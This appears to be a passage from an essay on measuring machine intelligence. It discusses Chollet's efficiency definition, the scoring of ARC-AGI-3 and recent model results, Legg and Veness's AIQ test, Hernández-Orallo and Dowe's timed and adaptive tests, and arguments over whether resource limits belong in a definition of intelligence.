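Chollet avoids this by assuming, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors. Study then counts as experience, so the score depends on how much teaching the expert needed, not on how much the expert now knows. This reading seems right, but a tester can't return a person to the state they were in before they studied. Chollet's practical answer is to use tasks that are new to everyone. Study may even help on such tasks, because general learning habits contain little of any particular solution. They therefore add little to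 P, but can greatly reduce the experience a person needs.

Differences in the agents' maximum reward are harder to deal with. The quick agent A settles at a reward of 0.9 per cycle, while the thorough agent B takes longer but reaches 1.0. If 0.9 is good enough, both succeed and A probably needs less experience. If the tester requires 0.95, A gets no credit. The ranking therefore depends on the skill threshold, as it earlier depended on γ.

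Chollet also gives a version of the formula for scoring each system at its own highest level of skill. Suppose A and B both have a P of 0.2 and equal generalisation difficulty, while A needs an E of 0.1 and B an E of 0.4. Leaving out G and ω, A scores 0.9/0.3 = 3 and B scores 1/0.6 = 1.67. A learns faster but reaches a lower level of skill, and it scores higher unless the tester values B's level at least 1.8 times as highly as A's. For comparisons between systems, Chollet recommends a fixed threshold that all of them can reach. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out anything only the slower learner can achieve.

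*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people intuitively mean by the word. It also asks what "efficiency" means. Chollet had already said that his definition was not the one true definition and that others might measure efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk instead of information. He defends his definition as a useful target for research, so showing that people also use the word in other ways doesn't refute him.

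### The first ARC puzzles

Chollet published his formula with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to hold priors and experience constant, rather than trying to calculate the formula for real systems. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid.

The puzzles avoid words and familiar symbols. They assume only knowledge that, according to one theory in psychology, people are born with, such as simple geometry, a sense of small numbers and the idea that objects persist. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't write the answers into their programs. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so speed of learning matters only because there are few examples to learn from.

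*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how developers can produce skill on ARC through training too. A developer has a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the model may have little left to learn during the test. The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

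A system's designers can also build skill into it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a fairly small network that the company designed around ARC's grids and trained only on ARC data. The network solved about 76 per cent of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC but only about 17 per cent in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2.

High scores on these versions are therefore hard to interpret. In the foundation's annual competition, the best result on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Both faster learning and better preparation may have contributed to that gain, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

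### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, measures speed more directly. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to use actions to discover them. Each action consists of pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning.

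The foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it takes the median number of actions among those who finished. If four people finished, ARC Prize uses the third-fastest. An agent's score for the level is

(human actions / agent's actions)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human standard therefore scores 25 per cent. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as that standard.

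Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the fifth level has five times the weight of the first. An agent that matches the human standard on four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75 per cent. Beating the human standard on one level can partly make up for being slow on another, but the ratio is capped at 1.15 and the score for a game at 100 per cent.

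Although the test grew out of Chollet's definition, its scoring rule is a temporal preference. The credit for finishing a level falls with the square of the number of actions, as weights do in quadratic discounting. The rule doesn't include priors or experience. The foundation tries to control for them by keeping most of the games private and making them different from existing games and from each other.

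Tying the scale to human performance avoids a problem with a fixed discount, which reduces a reward earned after twenty actions by the same amount on every level. Twenty actions are slow on a level that people finish in ten and fast on one that takes them fifty. The human baseline gives a workable meaning to Legg and Hutter's "as quickly as the problem allows", though it measures agents against how fast people are, not how fast any agent could be.

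The foundation also chose to square the ratio, to penalise very inefficient solutions more heavily. Suppose that all levels count equally. One agent matches the human standard on 45 per cent of them and fails the rest, while another finishes every level with twice as many actions as people need. The first agent scores 45 and the second scores 25. Without the square, the second would score 50 and beat the first, which would still score 45.

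The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of learning, because it includes the actions needed to carry out the solution. Suppose a level takes 40 actions for someone who knows the rules, and people need 10 more to discover them. An agent that needs 20 to discover them scores 69 per cent. On a level that takes only 5 actions once the rules are known, the agent scores 36 per cent if discovery again takes people 10 actions and the agent 20.

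The human standard has changed once. At launch, agents were compared with the second-best human player and got no extra credit for being faster, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the present rule, which uses the median player, to 14 April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation wanted to reduce the influence of luck in a single human run. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player 15, the change would have raised the score of an agent that took 20 from 25 to 56 per cent for the same play.

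*momom2's shortform* objects that the rule guarantees high human scores, punishes anything below them and hides superhuman performance. Much of this is fair. The foundation describes the games as fully solvable by humans, but a game qualified even if only two of the ten testers completed it, and people who failed a level don't affect the standard for that level.

### The results of 2026

At launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, about three months after its predecessor scored 0.43 per cent (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 per cent.

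These scores are now out of date. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that made fuller use of the model's memory. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. On average it needed 51.7 per cent fewer, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 per cent, also with the special software. The capped score can now hardly distinguish between models that learn these games faster than people do, so Momom2's complaint about superhuman performance has become a practical problem.

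The gap between Astra's two scores comes from what the model can remember. With the standard software, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other software preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long records. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent instead of 7.8 per cent. An agent that loses its reasoning after every action is a little like H.M., who could think well but had trouble building on what he had just worked out.

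Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher result to the harness, the software surrounding the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, by contrast, accepts general-purpose settings open to every user, but not software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. This fits his definition, since knowledge of the test adds to an agent's priors, while a better memory only lets it use its own experience. The foundation's paper gives an example of the software he excludes, a harness from Duke University that raised an earlier Claude model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

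How much the models had practised is less clear. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles may explain part of its gain. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

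A low score also does not necessarily mean slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1 per cent on the original test, averaged 29 steps per level on these, while people averaged 47. The medians were almost equal. The text versions cannot reproduce every spatial feature of the originals, and text may put people at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that some of the early gap came from people's visual priors. The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle, since models with the right handmade strategy could play some of the games in the original format.

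Astra's result is strong evidence that an AI system can learn new games of this kind from fewer actions than people need. It doesn't give a value for Chollet's formula, because nobody has measured the information Astra had before the test. According to ASCII.jp, the foundation itself says that a perfect score on a limited set of closed games wouldn't prove that a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI).

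### Scoring present abilities instead

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it by present ability, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities from 0 to 10 points each, following a theory that extends Cattell's division of intelligence into fluid and crystallized.

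Hendrycks and colleagues assign 30 of their 100 points to general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, so they give credit for knowledge that Chollet would count against the learner. An adult will usually outscore a six-year-old on their scale because the adult has learned calculus and history, but the child could score higher on Chollet's by learning new tasks from less information.

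Their scale still includes learning. Another of the ten abilities is long-term memory storage, which covers acquiring and keeping new information. The tests include linking unrelated items, recalling the gist of a story and remembering a user's corrections later. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 points in total, more than double GPT-4's 27, but both scored 0 for memory storage.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it retains nothing new between sessions. Such a system could still score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call it AGI, because they reserve that term for a score of 100, and their table of separate abilities would show its zero for retention. But anyone who saw only the total would think the system was close to AGI.

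H.M. would probably have lost most of the ten points for memory storage and some for retrieval, but kept many of the others. Under Chollet's definition, his loss would depend on which tasks are in scope. He could still learn to trace a star in a mirror, but he could not have learned any task that required remembering new facts from one day to the next, however much he was taught.

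## Trial length and thinking time in tests of artificial agents

An agent needs some number of cycles to learn and some computing time to choose each action. Universal intelligence, Υ, counts only the cycles, and the ARC-AGI-3 score likewise counts actions rather than seconds.

Trial length and thinking time can be traded for each other, since an agent that thinks longer about each observation may need fewer observations. Anyone who runs a real test must limit both, because the trial has to end and running the agent's computer costs money.

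### A test built from random programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness made an early attempt to turn Υ into a practical test, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A computer generates programs by choosing bits at random until each program ends, and every program serves as an environment. Short programs turn up most often, much as simple environments get the most weight in Υ, so the tester never has to compute K.

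The programs are written in a tiny language with eight instructions, such as moving along a tape or adding one to a number, plus one that writes a random symbol. In each cycle the program reads the agent's past actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. A random first bit determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average. Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle. This limit applies only to the environment, and the agent can think for as long as its owner will pay for the computing time.

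Legg and Veness ran trials of a fixed length in which every cycle counted equally. They considered geometric discounting but rejected it because it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. It would also take a lot of computation. To give much weight to learning over 100,000 cycles, a tester would need a horizon of about that length, and each trial would have to run for about 300,000 cycles to cover 95 per cent of the weight.

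A fixed trial length also expresses a temporal preference, since it gives full weight to every cycle up to the last and none to later ones. The quick agent A and the thorough agent B are tied at cycle 640, so A would rank first in a trial of 500 cycles and B would rank first in a trial of 1,000.

Legg and Veness compared five learning agents:

- Freq keeps the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
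- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation.
- Q(λ) also uses each new reward to correct its estimates for earlier steps.
- HLQ(λ) works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

In the main test, the programs used five symbols. Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computing to face that many. With trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of the list, from Freq to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected.

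In shorter trials every agent scored lower, but only MC-AIXI changed rank. Legg and Veness think its complex model learns slowly but is the most powerful in the end. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in short trials, but failed. It is a real example of an agent like B, whose rank depends on when the tester stops. Discounting gave results like those of the shorter trials, as expected, since both give little or no weight to late cycles.

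Legg and Veness also varied how much computing MC-AIXI did before each action. In trials of 50,000 cycles, its score rose consistently as it ran more simulations per cycle, even though it had the same number of cycles to learn from. The test did not penalize the extra computing, so an owner could raise the agent's AIQ by using a faster computer. The extra computing only reduced the number of programs on which Legg and Veness could test MC-AIXI, which made its score less precise but not lower.

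### Later experiments with AIQ

Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. The scores of the four simpler agents matched the original results well, but MC-AIXI's did not, so the most interesting result of 2011 is the least secure. Vadinský found that the number of available actions had some effect on the results, whereas Legg and Veness had seen no important effect. The differences between agents were also small, perhaps because the environments were too simple. He nevertheless judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of artificial systems then available in a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*.

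The clearest evidence that trial length matters comes from *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024), which compared Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks, vanilla policy gradient (VPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed widely when training was short. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG.

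The three agents score about equally in long trials, but Q-learning scores highest in the shortest ones. An AIQ score therefore means little without the trial length, and the whole curve of scores against trial length is more informative than any point on it. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, have since applied the test to a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

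### Scoring by the clock

Evaluating an agent over a fixed time, such as half an hour, is harder than evaluating it over a fixed number of cycles. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) illustrates this with students who get one exercise after another on an unfamiliar subject until the time runs out. The last column of the table shows one possible compromise between accuracy and speed, recalculated from the paper's counts.

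| Student | Exercises | Right | Share right | Share right × √exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 10 | 67% | 2.6 |
| Quick | 42 | 18 | 43% | 2.8 |
| Slow | 5 | 4 | 80% | 1.8 |
| Guesser | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.7 |
| Very fast guesser | 4,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.1% | 2.0 |

The very fast guesser has the highest total, the slow student has the highest share of right answers, and the quick student has the highest compromise score. But an even faster guesser could win on the compromise too. At the same success rate, a guesser who raced through 16 million exercises would score 4.0 and beat everyone. The same can happen under any formula in which speed can raise the score without limit.

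Another of Hernández-Orallo's students gets 13 of 25 exercises right and takes about 17 minutes to start answering every exercise correctly. The slow student reaches that point in about 10 minutes, after only two attempts. The compromise formula still gives the student with 25 exercises the higher score, 2.6 against 1.8, even though that student needed more minutes and more exercises to learn. The formula can therefore measure speed of working instead of speed of learning.

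Dividing the total by the number of exercises removes the reward for simply acting fast, but speed still affects the average indirectly. If one copy of agent B gets through 1,000 cycles in an hour, it averages 0.936 per cycle. A slower copy that gets through only 100 averages 0.36, because it spends most of the hour on its 80 cycles of exploration.

### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's environments

The tests that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010 use this average. They had objected that a bound on total reward favours hasty agents, and they wanted a test that worked for any agent, from an ape to a very fast program.

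If all rewards were positive, even random actions would earn a good deal in some environments. The test environments are therefore balanced, so that rewards range from −1 to 1 and random actions average 0. In one example, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and each cell has a button. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's earns −1 and the empty cell's earns 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is. An agent that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2, one that always presses either of the others averages −1/4, and one that presses at random averages 0. An agent that looks at the balls can earn 1 every time.

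Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add two further conditions. First, an agent must always be able to change its rewards within a limited number of actions, even after a mistake it can't undo. Second, environments must respond quickly. The measure of complexity adds the logarithm of an environment's longest response time to the length of its program, so a slow environment counts as more complex than a fast one with a program of the same length.

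They then ask how a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They warn that ignoring time makes intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, because exhaustive search would then be enough. Psychologists have long debated the role of speed too. They distinguish tests of speed from tests of what a person can solve at all. They usually put intelligence tests in the second group, because a dull person seems unable to solve many hard problems however long they have, although most IQ tests have a time limit.

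No fixed time per action suits both a person and a program that acts in microseconds. A limit long enough for the person would leave the program idle for most of the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore fix only the total time and let the agent set its own pace.

### Stopping after a lucky start

An agent that sets its own pace can score well without learning anything about its environment. Suppose that every random action wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability. The agent acts at random, very fast, until its total is above zero, and then does nothing for the rest of the test. If the first action wins, its average per action is 1. If that action loses, the agent continues until its wins outnumber its losses, as they eventually will. Hernández-Orallo notes that the expected average is a little under 0.6, although random action should earn 0.

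The remedy is to count fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle. If the agent has taken n actions, the last at time t, and the test ends at time τ (tau), then the score is the average of only the first

n* = n × t/τ

rewards, rounded down. An agent that keeps acting until the end has t close to τ, so almost everything counts.

Suppose the lucky agent acts once a second and gets −1, 1 and 1. Its total is above zero, so it stops after three seconds with an average of 1/3. If the test ends after four seconds, only 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 actions count, which rounds down to two, so the score is the average of −1 and 1, which is 0. If the test ends after six seconds, only the first action counts and the score is −1. If it lasts more than nine seconds, no actions count and the score is 0.

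This agent can't gain from stopping. It stops the first time its total reward rises above zero, so its total was zero or less after every earlier action. Once the formula drops the latest reward, the average of the remaining rewards can't be positive. For more complicated stopping rules, Hernández-Orallo proves that a random agent that eventually stops cannot keep a positive score as the test goes on.

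The formula can also lower the score of an honest agent that stops to think, because it removes the latest rewards first, and those are usually a learner's best. For example, an agent might take one action per second for 100 seconds, earning 0 for each of the first 50 actions and 1 for each of the next 50, because it has found the pattern. Its average is 0.5. If it then thinks for 50 seconds about a difficult choice and the test ends, only its first 66 actions count, and its score falls to 0.24.

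Hernández-Orallo accepts that no score of this kind removes every advantage from timing. An agent can still gain by waiting whenever its current score is higher than the score it expects after its next action. But he proves that no timing strategy is best in every balanced environment, so he treats good timing as part of the behaviour the test measures.

### A test that can stop at any time

A tester who doesn't know whether the next subject is a person, an ape or a program can't choose a suitable difficulty or length in advance. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let the test adjust both as it goes along. Their procedure has five steps:

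1. Start with environments of the lowest complexity, 1, and a time of one microsecond.
2. Pick an environment of about the current complexity that the agent hasn't met before, and let the agent act in it until the time is up.
3. Record its average reward, r, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the complexity by 1 + r/2 and the time by 1.5.
5. Return to step 2. Whenever the test stops, the score is the average of all the recorded rewards.

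The next environment is therefore 1.5 times as complex after a perfect round and half as complex after the worst possible round. If no new environments remain at a level, the test moves up a level even if the agent has done badly.

Tying the change in complexity to the reward makes it harder to cheat. If complexity moved up or down by a fixed step, an agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 in the next to get back to an easy one, and average about 0.5 without solving anything hard. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 multiplies the complexity by 1.5, and the agent needs a reward of −2/3 to return to the old level. Alternating between these two rewards still averages 1/6, so the rule greatly reduces the gain from cheating but doesn't remove it. The ban on repeating environments limits the remaining gain, since the easy ones eventually run out.

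Time affects the score because a slow agent earns 0 in every round that ends before it can act. The first 35 rounds last less than a second each. The table shows the highest score that an agent needing one second per action can get, by earning the maximum in every longer round.

| Length of test | Rounds completed | Rounds under one second | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 50 | 35 | 0.30 |
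| One day | 60 | 35 | 0.42 |
| One year | 74 | 35 | 0.53 |

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but its importance falls very slowly because each round takes 50% longer than the one before. A person who never made a mistake would still be far behind a program that had earned 0.6 in every round for a year.

They allow that the tester could start with rounds of several seconds for people, but also argue that results aren't comparable when a tester sets the difficulty and time beforehand to suit the subject. Comparing a person with a program thus seems to require either a common starting time, which heavily favours the program, or separate ones, which bring back the problem the test was meant to solve.

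They also describe a version that measures rounds in cycles instead of seconds, and recommend using both versions on an unknown agent. This seems the best solution, because a single score would not distinguish slow thinking from poor learning. An agent that does badly on the timed version but well on the cycle version is a slow thinker, and one that does badly on both is probably a poor learner.

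### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave 20 people and the Q-learning algorithm a simplified version of this test that ignored speed and didn't adapt to the subject. The people were research students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Each exercise took place in a space of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, each repeated a fixed sequence of moves through the space. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The subject could see every cell but didn't know which character was which. A full test had seven exercises, which ranged from 20 steps in the smallest space to 80 in the largest and totaled 350 steps.

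Q-learning averaged 0.259 per step and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse in more complex environments, and the correlation between complexity and performance was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They think their test isn't general enough, for several reasons. The sample was small. The environments gave high weight to simple patterns and allowed no rich interaction, since Good and Evil never reacted to anything. People do well partly by using what they already know and by interacting with others, and neither helped much here. Some participants also found the patterns in the largest spaces very hard. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness suggest a similar explanation, that the patterns'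 random structure suited algorithms better than people.

Preparation may also have mattered. To choose Q-learning's two settings, the experimenters tried 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, using random environments of various sizes. This tuning took four billion steps, compared with 350 in the test itself, although the program kept only the two settings from it. The people had only written instructions, but they could carry what they learned from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning started each one from scratch.

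One of the chosen values was a discount factor of 0.35, which gives an effective horizon of about one and a half steps. If an agent that barely looks past its next move does best, the environments can't have required much planning.

Longer exercises would probably not have helped the people. Q-learning usually needs many steps to reach its best performance, so Insa-Cabrera and colleagues expect that more steps might only have increased its advantage. Measuring physical time instead of steps would have helped the people even less. The test allowed about four seconds for each human action, or about 23 minutes in total, while an ordinary computer can run 350 steps of Q-learning in a fraction of a second. The result is therefore hard to attribute to either the number of steps or the physical time. It more likely reflects the choice of environments, which changing the time limits would not correct.

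### Do limited resources belong in the definition?

Some researchers think a definition of intelligence should mention the resources that thinking uses. Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines it as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources".

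Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that adding limited resources to the definition of intelligence is either superfluous or wrong. If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a far more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

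The rat example is a good argument against rating an agent as more intelligent for having a small brain, but it is a weaker argument about time. Suppose two people can solve exactly the same problems, but one needs a minute for each and the other needs a year. Many people would call the quicker one more intelligent, even if they agree with Legg and Hutter about the rat.

Legg and Hutter's claim that the addition is superfluous also fits their informal definition better than their formula. An agent that thinks too slowly will fail at many goals in the real world, so "ability to achieve goals" already covers speed. But Υ does not penalize thinking time, so the limits that they call a fact of life have no effect on it, and the highest score goes to AIXI, which is uncomputable.

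Wang could accept the other half of Legg and Hutter's argument, that a machine with enough computing power to search through every possibility would be extremely useful, and still keep his definition, because for him intelligence is what a system needs when it can't do that. Legg and Hutter have similar doubts about brute force, but Wang also gives a system little credit for trying out a vast number of solutions internally.

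In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure that directly includes the computing resources an agent uses. He first modified Υ by weighting environments and goals according to how likely the agent is to face them, instead of by simplicity alone, and called the result pragmatic general intelligence. He then divided the agent's success by the resources it used, and called this efficient pragmatic general intelligence.

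Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent achieves 0.9 of the possible reward using 100 units of computing, and another achieves 0.8 using 10. The first scores higher on reward alone, but dividing reward by computing gives scores of 0.009 and 0.08, which puts the second far ahead. But an agent that achieves almost nothing can also do well by this measure if it uses little enough computing. One that achieves 0.01 with a hundredth of a unit scores 1, more than ten times as much as either of the others. If brain mass measured resources, Legg and Hutter's rat would score several hundred times as much as a human.

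Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence per unit of computing a key goal of AI, and deny only that this ratio is intelligence itself. Goertzel defined the measure both with and without dividing by computing resources, so the disagreement is largely about which version should be called intelligence. It seems clearer to report both values separately, for the same reason that the two versions of the anytime test are more informative together.

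*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* instead lets the environment change at any step of the agent's computation, so thinking time lowers the agent's score only as much as the delay hurts it in that situation. A goalkeeper who works out the right dive after the ball is in the net has failed, while someone playing chess by post loses nothing by thinking overnight. In keeping with Legg and Hutter's view of the rat, an agent gets no extra credit for having a small brain, but it scores lower if it thinks too slowly to achieve its goals, as Kurzweil and Wang would want.

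This seems the best of the proposals, because it treats speed as one more condition of success and doesn't require deciding how much reward a given amount of computing is worth. But the tester still has to decide how fast the environments change. If most of them change every microsecond, no person can score well, and if most change once a century, speed hardly matters.
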